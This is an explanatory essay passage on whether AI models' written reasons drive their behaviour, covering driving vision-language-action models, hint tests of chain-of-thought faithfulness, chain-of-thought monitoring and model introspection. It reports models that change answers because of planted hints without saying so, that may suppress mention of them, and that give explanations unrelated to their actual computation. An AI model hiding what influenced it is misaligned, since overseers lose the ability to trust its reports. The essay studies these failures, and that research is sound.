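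The store covers the images as well as the text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can draw on all of it at every layer. The written reasoning can therefore influence the path, but the action expert could also work from the images alone. A concept layer is meant to rule out that second possibility, which Alpamayo allows. Researchers have begun to test how much the words matter, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the stated direction does not reliably predict the direction of the path.

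Other designs use language only during training. DiMA, which Alpamayo-R1 mentions, transfers knowledge from a vision-language model into a planner that then drives without a language model. If a carmaker added a text generator to such a planner, the generated sentences would be rationalisations in Kim and colleagues' sense, because the planner would not use them as input.

Nvidia's training sentences follow stricter rules than the ones from 2018. Its researchers complained that some sentences in earlier datasets gave vague advice to "be cautious", or cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. Nvidia's annotators watch the two seconds before a decision and list what might matter. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the driver's decision from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lane, and write a reason using only causes they already listed. The full set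 has 700,000 video segments. People verified about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produced most of the others.

These reasons still come from onlookers who have seen what the car did next. The fixed list also restricts the model's language more than it appears to. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never writes that it is pulling over, abandoning a manoeuvre or briefly crossing a lane line to get round something.

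After this imitation stage, Nvidia trains the model further with three rewards. For reasoning, another AI model scores from 0 to 5 how well the text agrees with the reference explanation. For consistency, a set of rules awards 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matches the path and 0 otherwise. The third reward favours smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to what an expert driver did. Alpamayo-R1 reports that this stage raised the reasoning score by 45% and consistency by 37%. But the consistency rules check only the manoeuvre, so "slowing for the pedestrian" earns the full point even if the car slowed for a shadow.

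The best argument for this design is that it improves the driving. On difficult scenes, Nvidia compared small models trained with and without written reasons. Each model proposed six paths for the next six seconds, and the closest was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's route with reasons and 0.99 metres without them. In simulation, the reasoning model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users than a model that produced only paths. These results are good evidence that learning to write reasons helps a model drive, but weaker evidence that any particular sentence affected the path. A model could learn from the training text to notice pedestrians earlier and then choose its path without using the reasons it writes.

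### On the road in late 2026

Nvidia has run Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to go from camera images to a path. The larger models in the family are mainly for training smaller ones. The Next Web reports that Alpamayo 2 Super is not meant to run in a car, and that developers are supposed to use it to train smaller models that can.

Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces one of these smaller models, Alpamayo 2 Edge. It has 2 billion parameters and needs 160 to 190 milliseconds on Nvidia's in-car computer. To save time, it writes its reasoning only when needed, not in routine driving. If it mistakes a dangerous scene for a routine one and crashes, it may therefore leave no explanation. During training, Nvidia used a separate model, AlpaJudge, to score the reasoning and supply rewards. Nvidia calibrated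 AlpaJudge to human judgments, so here too people's sense of a good explanation shapes what the model learns to write.

Most commercial use is still planned. The ride-hailing company Bolt intends to run at least 25,000 Lucid cars in Europe with Nvidia's Alpamayo software, and hopes to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027. Volvo is also adopting the software. But Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects was a full commercial service on public roads in late October. Zurvas reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (2026) that Mercedes and Nvidia have already built a driver-assistance system for city streets.

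A carmaker with an Nvidia contract can combine Nvidia's computers and sensors with its own driving software, so its cars may not write reasons for their decisions. Even if a car runs Alpamayo, the carmaker might show the car's written reasons only to engineers.

### What explanations do to the people who hear them

Upol Ehsan, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took a test ride in an Uber self-driving car. A screen for nervous passengers marked hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. Ehsan found it more strange than reassuring and wondered about a car that could really explain itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020).

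Ehsan and his colleague Mark Riedl built a system that gives a reason for every move in the video game Frogger. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played, then adapted a translation network to turn moves into sentences such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck." Its explanations are rationalisations too, because they are based on what human players said, not on the workings of the neural network that made the moves.

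Ehsan and Riedl think explanations in words are useful anyway. Ehsan wants an explanation to provoke reflection, not just agreement. Riedl recalled that commentators at the match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol talked about what the program was seeing and thinking. He said AlphaGo did not work that way, but the commentary was essential to understanding what was happening.

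A driver who supervises a self-driving car has to judge when to take over. Explanations help that driver only if they raise trust more when the car is right than when it is wrong. A systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), cites an evaluation in which adding text to visual explanations increased trust among users and manufacturers. But more trust can also lead drivers to let more mistakes through. Suppose a car makes 10 bad manoeuvres in every 100, and its driver lets 80% of manoeuvres pass, good and bad alike. If explanations raise that share to 95% for both, the driver will let through an average of 9.5 bad manoeuvres instead of 8.

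Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and her colleagues tested two popular tools that explain models with charts. They gave 11 of the company's AI professionals a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The tools sometimes helped participants spot missing values, but more often participants misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some could not say what the charts showed. The tools made participants more eager to use the model even when they felt something was wrong with it, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations so that they made no sense. A survey of about 200 other practitioners found similar confusion and misplaced confidence.

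Harmanpreet Kaur, one of Vaughan's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that people had justified oddities in the data "by creating narratives that explained them", in effect confabulating reasons for the model's behavior. The study was small and used charts, so we cannot tell from it how much a spoken reason would sway a driver. But its participants were professionals with time to think, and most drivers will have neither the expertise nor the time.

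Replacing sentences with numbers would not remove the problem. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) revisits a study by Ehsan and others that compared three kinds of explanation: sentences that gave a reason, sentences that gave none, and bare numbers. People with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with a background associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they could not fully understand them, while those without one inferred that the system must be intelligent because they could not follow the numbers.

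## Do the reasons a model writes drive what it does?

A passenger who reads "slowing for the cyclist" on a screen cannot tell from the sentence whether the car is slowing because of the cyclist. Researchers can test this by changing one thing and running the model again, as in the counterfactual test for ALVINN's bridge. They tried this first on language models, because a changed multiple-choice answer is easier to recognise than a meaningfully different path along a road.

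### Planted hints

The standard test starts with a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask it once as it stands, then again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The score is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose written reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

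In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

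Those models are now old. Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with published weights, several of them from late 2025 and early 2026, and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), and next least likely to acknowledge a user's opinion (53.9%).

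These percentages depend heavily on the grader. In another paper, Young (2026) ran three automatic graders over the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A gap of a few points between models in different studies therefore means very little.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the grader reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it, so the gap could arise without suppression. Either way, people who see only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. For many of the newest commercial models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, and the full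 reasoning may mention a hint that the summary omits.

### How Claude explained its arithmetic

An explanation can also describe a process that never took place. In a 2025 study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic traced how the model added 36 and 59 and found two sets of activations working in parallel. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, while the other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

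When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Most people would explain the sum that way, and Claude had learned to explain addition from text people wrote. It had learned to do addition separately, through whatever adjustments to its weights gave the right answers. Similarly, when the students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment explained why they had named Tide, they gave ordinary reasons and almost never mentioned the word pairs.

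Claude gave this explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying step first and used that text to get the answer, the same explanation might have been accurate. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, written reasoning comes early enough to affect the answer, but researchers have to test whether it does.

### Incomplete or false?

Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any readable account has to leave things out. An account that omits the professor may be incomplete without being false.

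Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual bad results with three small language models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced all the written reasoning in these failed accounts with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the text. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of the failed accounts from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, but generally in fewer than 20% from the other two. A second method, which trains a model to forget one reasoning step at a time, gave a more favourable result. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the accounts the researchers could examine contained a step that affected the answer. The published version of the paper extends the comparison to reasoning models.

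They also let each model try a question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint at least once in 16 tries was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that much of the problem is incompleteness. But a high figure is easy to reach this way. If a model mentions the hint with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one mention in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

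If a single explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it. Someone who reads only one explanation would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Extra tries barely helped when the hint was in the metadata or took the form of black squares beside the answers, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that this looks like genuine unfaithfulness.

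Their strongest argument is that written reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence on the answer without mentioning the hint. They found this by separating the hint's direct effect from its effect through the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* makes a similar proposal. The professor's opinion may nudge the model towards facts that favour A, and those facts then lead it to A, rather than the model choosing A first and making up a justification afterwards. The written steps then do drive the answer, but a reader still doesn't learn why they leaned one way, which could be what a crash investigator needs to know.

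METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers a different defence. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats written reasoning as scratch paper, which should be most revealing when a model cannot do the task without it. A hint that names the answer requires no working out, so METR wrote harder clues, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. It paired them with mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

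In 21,272 runs with clues that a model had to work through in writing, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, because a model could misstate where it got the numbers and still pass if it wrote out the calculation. METR also had another model read the reasoning without the original prompt. It detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. The reasoning was therefore good evidence of what the models were doing, even when the models misstated where the answer came from.

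METR tested models from 2025 and used unnatural prompts to make them rely on the clues. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeats a related experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reports that the divide between simple and complex tasks persists. It finds no clear relationship between how often a model follows hints and how often it conceals them.

This defence is weaker for driving, because a network can drive without writing anything, as PilotNet did. Nvidia's small models followed the human route almost as closely when trained without written reasons. Words might be necessary in a rare scene that takes several steps to work out, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. They may be optional when a car follows a lane or brakes for a pedestrian, and METR's result gives no assurance about written reasons that a model doesn't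 need.

### Reasoning about pictures

When a model reasons about images, its text may also fail to match what the images show. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPD-Faith Bench* with a game of spot the difference. They made 3,000 pairs of photographs with known differences by changing an object's colour, moving it or removing it. A model cannot get far by guessing what such photographs usually contain, because it has to compare the two.

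One part of the test has models judge whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. GPT-4o did this on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 16.5% and 37.5%. Lv and colleagues conclude that models guess when they cannot see the difference clearly. But several open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs. MiniCPM-V-2.6's rate, for instance, fell from 23.0% to 10.9%. A model that misses small differences can answer "same" both times, so a low rate of contradiction may only mean that the model cannot detect those differences.

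In pairs of pictures with several differences, the best of the 12 models, GLM-4.5V, detected a change 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3% for what the benchmark calls faithful reasoning. That score measures whether the text matches the pictures. A description can match them perfectly without having influenced the answer, so the benchmark does not measure faithfulness in the sense used for the hint tests.

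Lv and colleagues get closer to the causes by looking inside the models. In some failures, attention never settled on the changed object, while in others it settled on the right place but the text still described the wrong change. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the image also declined as the model wrote. When they strengthened the image's influence during writing, along with two other adjustments, the reasoning score of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 29.5% to 33.7%. The small gain fits their explanation, but most of the errors remained. The decline in attention suggests that a driving model that writes before it steers may describe the road less accurately the more it writes.

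### Editing a driving model's reasons

Song and colleagues had earlier trained driving models with and without written reasoning. They found that planning could stay strong without the reasoning, and proposed that it was a "byproduct" of planning. Their experiment compared differently trained models, so it could not show whether any one model relied on what it wrote. In October 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested that directly in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by editing models' written reasons.

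The study used four driving VLAs. Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 write one sentence before their action expert produces the path. The study's version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained by reward (reinforcement learning). AutoVLA writes its path as a continuation of its text. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes a summary of its internal state to a planner. The scenes came from two sets of recorded drives, DriveLM (799 drives) and Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV (349 drives).

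For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasoning and produce a path. They then put an edited text in place of the original, kept everything else the same, and had the model produce a new path. They made five kinds of edit:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right".
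- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the way was clear.
- They swapped in a decision from another scene.

A path may shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had each text paraphrased, and subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

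A shift here is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and rewording it moves the path by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is the difference, 0.6 metres.

To judge whether 0.6 metres is a lot, the researchers blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The average shift was 2.4 to 3.3 metres, depending on the model. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that shift, calculated from the distances in the study.

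| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | ORION, DriveLM | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 19.0% | 25.9% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Filler | 16.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Decision rewritten | 8.3% | 10.1% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Decision negated | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Decision from another scene | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

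AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. On average across the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing the content had 3.26%. AutoVLA reacted somewhat to a rewritten decision. ORION reacted little to any change, and telling it to do the opposite moved its path no more than a paraphrase did.

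Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its sentence made almost no difference, but all three changes to its meaning moved the path, by up to 19.46% of the blanking effect. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the rewritten decision. Since the two models share a design, the reinforcement learning may have made the path more sensitive to the words.

The researchers conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly connected. For Alpamayo-1.5, that conclusion depends on how one interprets the comparison with blanking the cameras. Blanking them removes the lanes, traffic and signals all at once, so changing one sentence could hardly have as large an effect. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which can be the difference between stopping before a crosswalk and stopping on it.

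Low sensitivity to such edits could also be desirable. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the edited text reads that the way is clear, a safe car should act on the camera image. But low sensitivity would still mean that the text is a poor guide to what controls the car.

Another limitation is that the measurements record how far the path moved, but not whether it moved as the new text described. A model that moved right when its text changed to "nudge left" would score as highly as one that moved the same distance left.

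*CausalDriveBench* includes a small experiment that seems to conflict with the result for Alpamayo-1.5. The model was given contradictory reasons in one scene, and its path did not change at all. One scene can show that the model sometimes ignores its reasoning, but the 349 scenes in the KAIST study are much better evidence of how it usually behaves. The benchmark also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and the error in its paths, so a model that explains scenes well does not necessarily drive well, or the reverse.

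### Taking away the reason

The KAIST researchers also tested the reasons by changing the picture. When a model named an object as the reason for its manoeuvre, they erased the object from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. People checked the edited frames and discarded any in which a trace remained, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not run this test on ORION.

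None of the new texts cited the missing object as if it were still there. This is encouraging because it shows that the models' sentences depend on what the cameras show and are not just stock phrases. But the paths did not always change when the sentences did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it was nudging right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it was nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet its path stayed much the same.

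Removing the truck did not change the path, so either the truck had not caused the first path or something else in the scene was enough to produce it. Either way, a passenger who read the two sentences would have believed the plan had changed when it had not. The study gives examples of such mismatches but no count, so it does not show how common they are.

### Left, right and the end of the path

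The researchers also compared the model's unedited text with its path. They selected scenes in which the model wrote that the car would go left or right, then checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |
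| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Their "left" and "right" paths also ended in almost the same place, with medians 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 metres apart for Alpamayo-R1. For AutoVLA on DriveLM, the gap was 7.06 metres.

These are the study's most striking numbers, but the end of the path is a doubtful measure of a small nudge. A car that moves half a metre to the left to pass a barricade may be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later. The bend of the road matters even more. On a curve of radius R, a car that simply follows its lane for a distance d ends up to one side of its original heading by roughly:

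sideways distance = d² ÷ (2 × R)

At 50 km/h, a 6.4-second path covers about 89 metres. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the path ends about 4 metres to the right. A car that nudged half a metre to the left on this road would count as contradicting itself.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) guarded against this mistake. They used an AI model to label manoeuvres in recorded drives and instructed it not to treat sideways distance alone as evidence of a manoeuvre, because a car following a curving road moves sideways even when it keeps to its lane.

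AutoVLA's high score may partly reflect easier cases. A gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its stated directions were full turns, for which the end of the path is a fair test. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which the text and the path can both follow without either affecting the other. A better measure for nudges would be the car's largest departure from the centre of its lane, compared with the same model's path when its text names the other side.

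The Alpamayo models' text and paths can still disagree about speed, which a bend in the road cannot explain. When Foutter and colleagues added a cyclist to a recorded scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but its path steered without slowing down.

### Training the words and the path to agree

Engineers could respond by rewarding agreement. Nvidia already does this in a simple form, with rules that check whether the manoeuvre in the text matches the path. In July 2026 Foutter and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and one also at Nvidia, tried something more thorough. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a decision such as "yield" or "turn right", and then outputs a path. They checked five links:

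1. Does the description fit the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

To score the links during training, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples as consistent or inconsistent, then trained a smaller model, a critic called Pinocchio, to reproduce the labels. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The driving model then earned rewards for accurate paths and for links that Pinocchio labeled consistent.

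The table shows the results on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| What training rewarded | Path error | Consistent overall | Path carries out decision | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
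| Reasoning like an expert's, scored by an AI judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent model, though accuracy fell slightly and almost 4 in 10 outputs still failed. Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce what Gemini rates highly.

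Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles into 66 scenes. They report that their model responded in both its reasoning and its path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 did. But the rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes against three, so the difference could easily be chance. Both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

Better agreement between a model's words and its path is useful, because a passenger who reads "yielding" can at least expect the car to slow down. But the two can agree without the words driving the path, because both can follow from the same image. A model might recognise a right turn from the image, write "turn right" and steer right, and it would pass the checks even if the path never depended on the text. AutoVLA may work partly in this way, since its path usually went in the stated direction but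 changed little when researchers altered the content of its reasoning. The second row of the table also suggests that agreement can arise this way, since rewarding accurate paths raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4% with no reward for consistent reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that, with a perfect judge, a model whose path comes from its reasoning must pass all five checks, but that passing them does not guarantee the path comes from the reasoning. Their definition of this stronger property requires that if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path turns right, even if the image favors the original plan. They consider the property generally impractical to train for directly.

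It is more practical as a test, because the KAIST researchers have already shown how to replace a model's text and how to erase an object convincingly. The next step is to combine the two and check the direction of the change as well as its size. Researchers could use a scene with a cyclist on the right and an empty lane on the left, where moving left and staying in lane are both safe. They would run the model with the cyclist present and with the cyclist erased, in each case once with a text that gives the cyclist as a reason to move left and once with a text that gives the clear road as a reason to stay in lane. If the car moves left whenever the cyclist is there, whatever the text, the image determines the manoeuvre. If the car follows the text whether or not the cyclist is there, the text determines it. For the stated reason to be true as well, the model must, when writing its own text,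 mention the cyclist when the cyclist is there and drop both the reason and the manoeuvre when the cyclist is gone, across hundreds of scenes.

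## Can a model describe its own choices better than an observer can?

Besides reading the reasons a model writes while it works, an investigator could ask it in a new conversation what it tends to do and what it gives weight to. A correct answer would do little to show that the model can describe its own choices better than an observer can if another model could have given the same answer from the same evidence.

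A language model has a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words. A model that has just written an erratic story might correctly report that its temperature is high, but it could infer this from the story without any access to its own inner workings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a different model, given the same prompt and text, inferred the temperature just as well.

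Nisbett and Wilson had the same problem with people who rated a job applicant, because the raters' reports agreed closely with outsiders' guesses. Researchers can give a language model a harder test by training the observer on thousands of examples of the model's behavior.

### A model against its observer

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues set up the comparison with two models, which we can call A and B:

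1. They recorded A's answers to a large number of short prompts.
2. They gave A further training, known as *fine-tuning*, on questions about those answers, such as what the second letter of its answer would be.
3. They fine-tuned B on the same questions, with the same correct answers about A.
4. They asked both models about A's answers to sets of prompts that neither had seen in training.

B could learn any pattern that A had learned from the examples, so an advantage for A would suggest that A was using something the examples did not contain. The researchers asked for a property of the answer, such as its second letter, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just respond to the prompt. They did not let the models write out their reasoning first.

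| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the gap cannot come from one model being better at the task in general. More examples would not have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

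The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it to imitate another model's answers to 1,000 prompts, none of which asked GPT-4o about itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would add to "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed with longer answers. When they predicted the mood of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer.

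The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether pressure such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer, which is closer to what an investigator would ask. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### A near-twin as the observer

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage. They tested 21 models with published weights, without any fine-tuning, on judgements about grammar. Grammar suits this purpose because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure its preference directly:

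preference = ln(probability of sentence 1) − ln(probability of sentence 2)

If a model gives "The cats sleep" a probability of 4 in 10,000 and "The cats sleeps" 1 in 10,000, its preference for the first is the natural log of their ratio, ln 4, or about 1.39. The researchers also asked each model directly which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model's replies depend on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

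A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its replies would match its own probabilities better than an unrelated model's even without introspection. Song and colleagues therefore included some models, among the 21 they tested, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After allowing for similarity, they found no extra advantage for a model paired with itself. The correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although the models answered the grammar questions well above chance. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even with strings of random words that had no correct continuation.

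Both studies can be right. Binder and colleagues saw an advantage only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. The tasks also differ. A model can work out a one-word answer and then describe it, but it may use a different computation to answer a question about grammar than to assign a sentence its probability.

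GPT-4o and Llama are also very different models, and a model nearly identical to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. In that case, the advantage would come from having the same mechanisms, not from observing them. A person can likewise predict her reply to a question by imagining that someone has asked it, without knowing why she would reply that way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the evidence as showing that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but not that they are aware of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection.

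### Macbeth chooses a flat

An investigator wants to know what a choice depended on, which is harder than predicting the choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report this. Their task was much like the one in which people chose between homes, except that the researchers set the weight given to each attribute.

They used 100 characters, each of whom faced one type of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. They then generated 50 choices per character and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on all 5,000. The examples showed which option the character picked but not the weights.

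This invented version has three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Macbeth chooses the flat with the higher weighted total, calculated the same way as for the two renters.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Flat A | Flat B | A model's report | A common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −70 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 80 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −60 | 30 |
| Natural light | 90 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 60 |

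Flat A scores −22 and flat B scores −4, so Macbeth chooses B. Someone relying on common sense would guess that he likes space, high ceilings and light, and those guesses correlate at −0.06 with his weights. The model's report correlates at 0.56, close to what the real models first achieved. The report is right that he likes light and dislikes high ceilings, but it misses his strong dislike of space.

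After the fine-tuning, the researchers had each model make new choices for every character and used them to estimate the weights it was using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers presented a choice and asked the model to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model could not see any earlier choices, so it could not work out the weights from them. The table shows how well its reports correlated with the weights it was using.

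| Model's training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None on these characters | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The choices, then examples of accurate self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The near-zero figures in the top row rule out common sense as the explanation. For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

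These results show that models can report quite detailed facts about how they choose, but not that they have privileged access to those facts. The untrained models were not a fair comparison because they had no information about Macbeth's choices. An observer who had seen those choices could have estimated the weights statistically, as the researchers did to get the figures they scored the reports against.

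### A stored fact or an observed decision?

A model could also report its weights accurately without observing any decision. It could learn from fifty examples of Macbeth's choices that Macbeth dislikes large flats, much as it could from a novel, and repeat this whenever someone asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught the model both the weights and a tendency to report them.

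The difference matters after a failure. An odd phrase in the prompt might make the model pick a large flat for Macbeth on one occasion. If its explanation comes from a stored fact, the model will still report that size counted against the flat.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs that a model's reports and choices have a common cause. They repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could examine. The largest Qwen3 model they trained learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. Early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. The researchers could not explain why the reports of two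 smaller models tended to run opposite to their choices.

A model can therefore learn to follow a rule without being able to state it. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model reports its preferences accurately once training has moved them into earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words can use them. When they trained only roughly the first quarter to half of the layers in a medium-sized model that normally reported badly, its reports became much more accurate.

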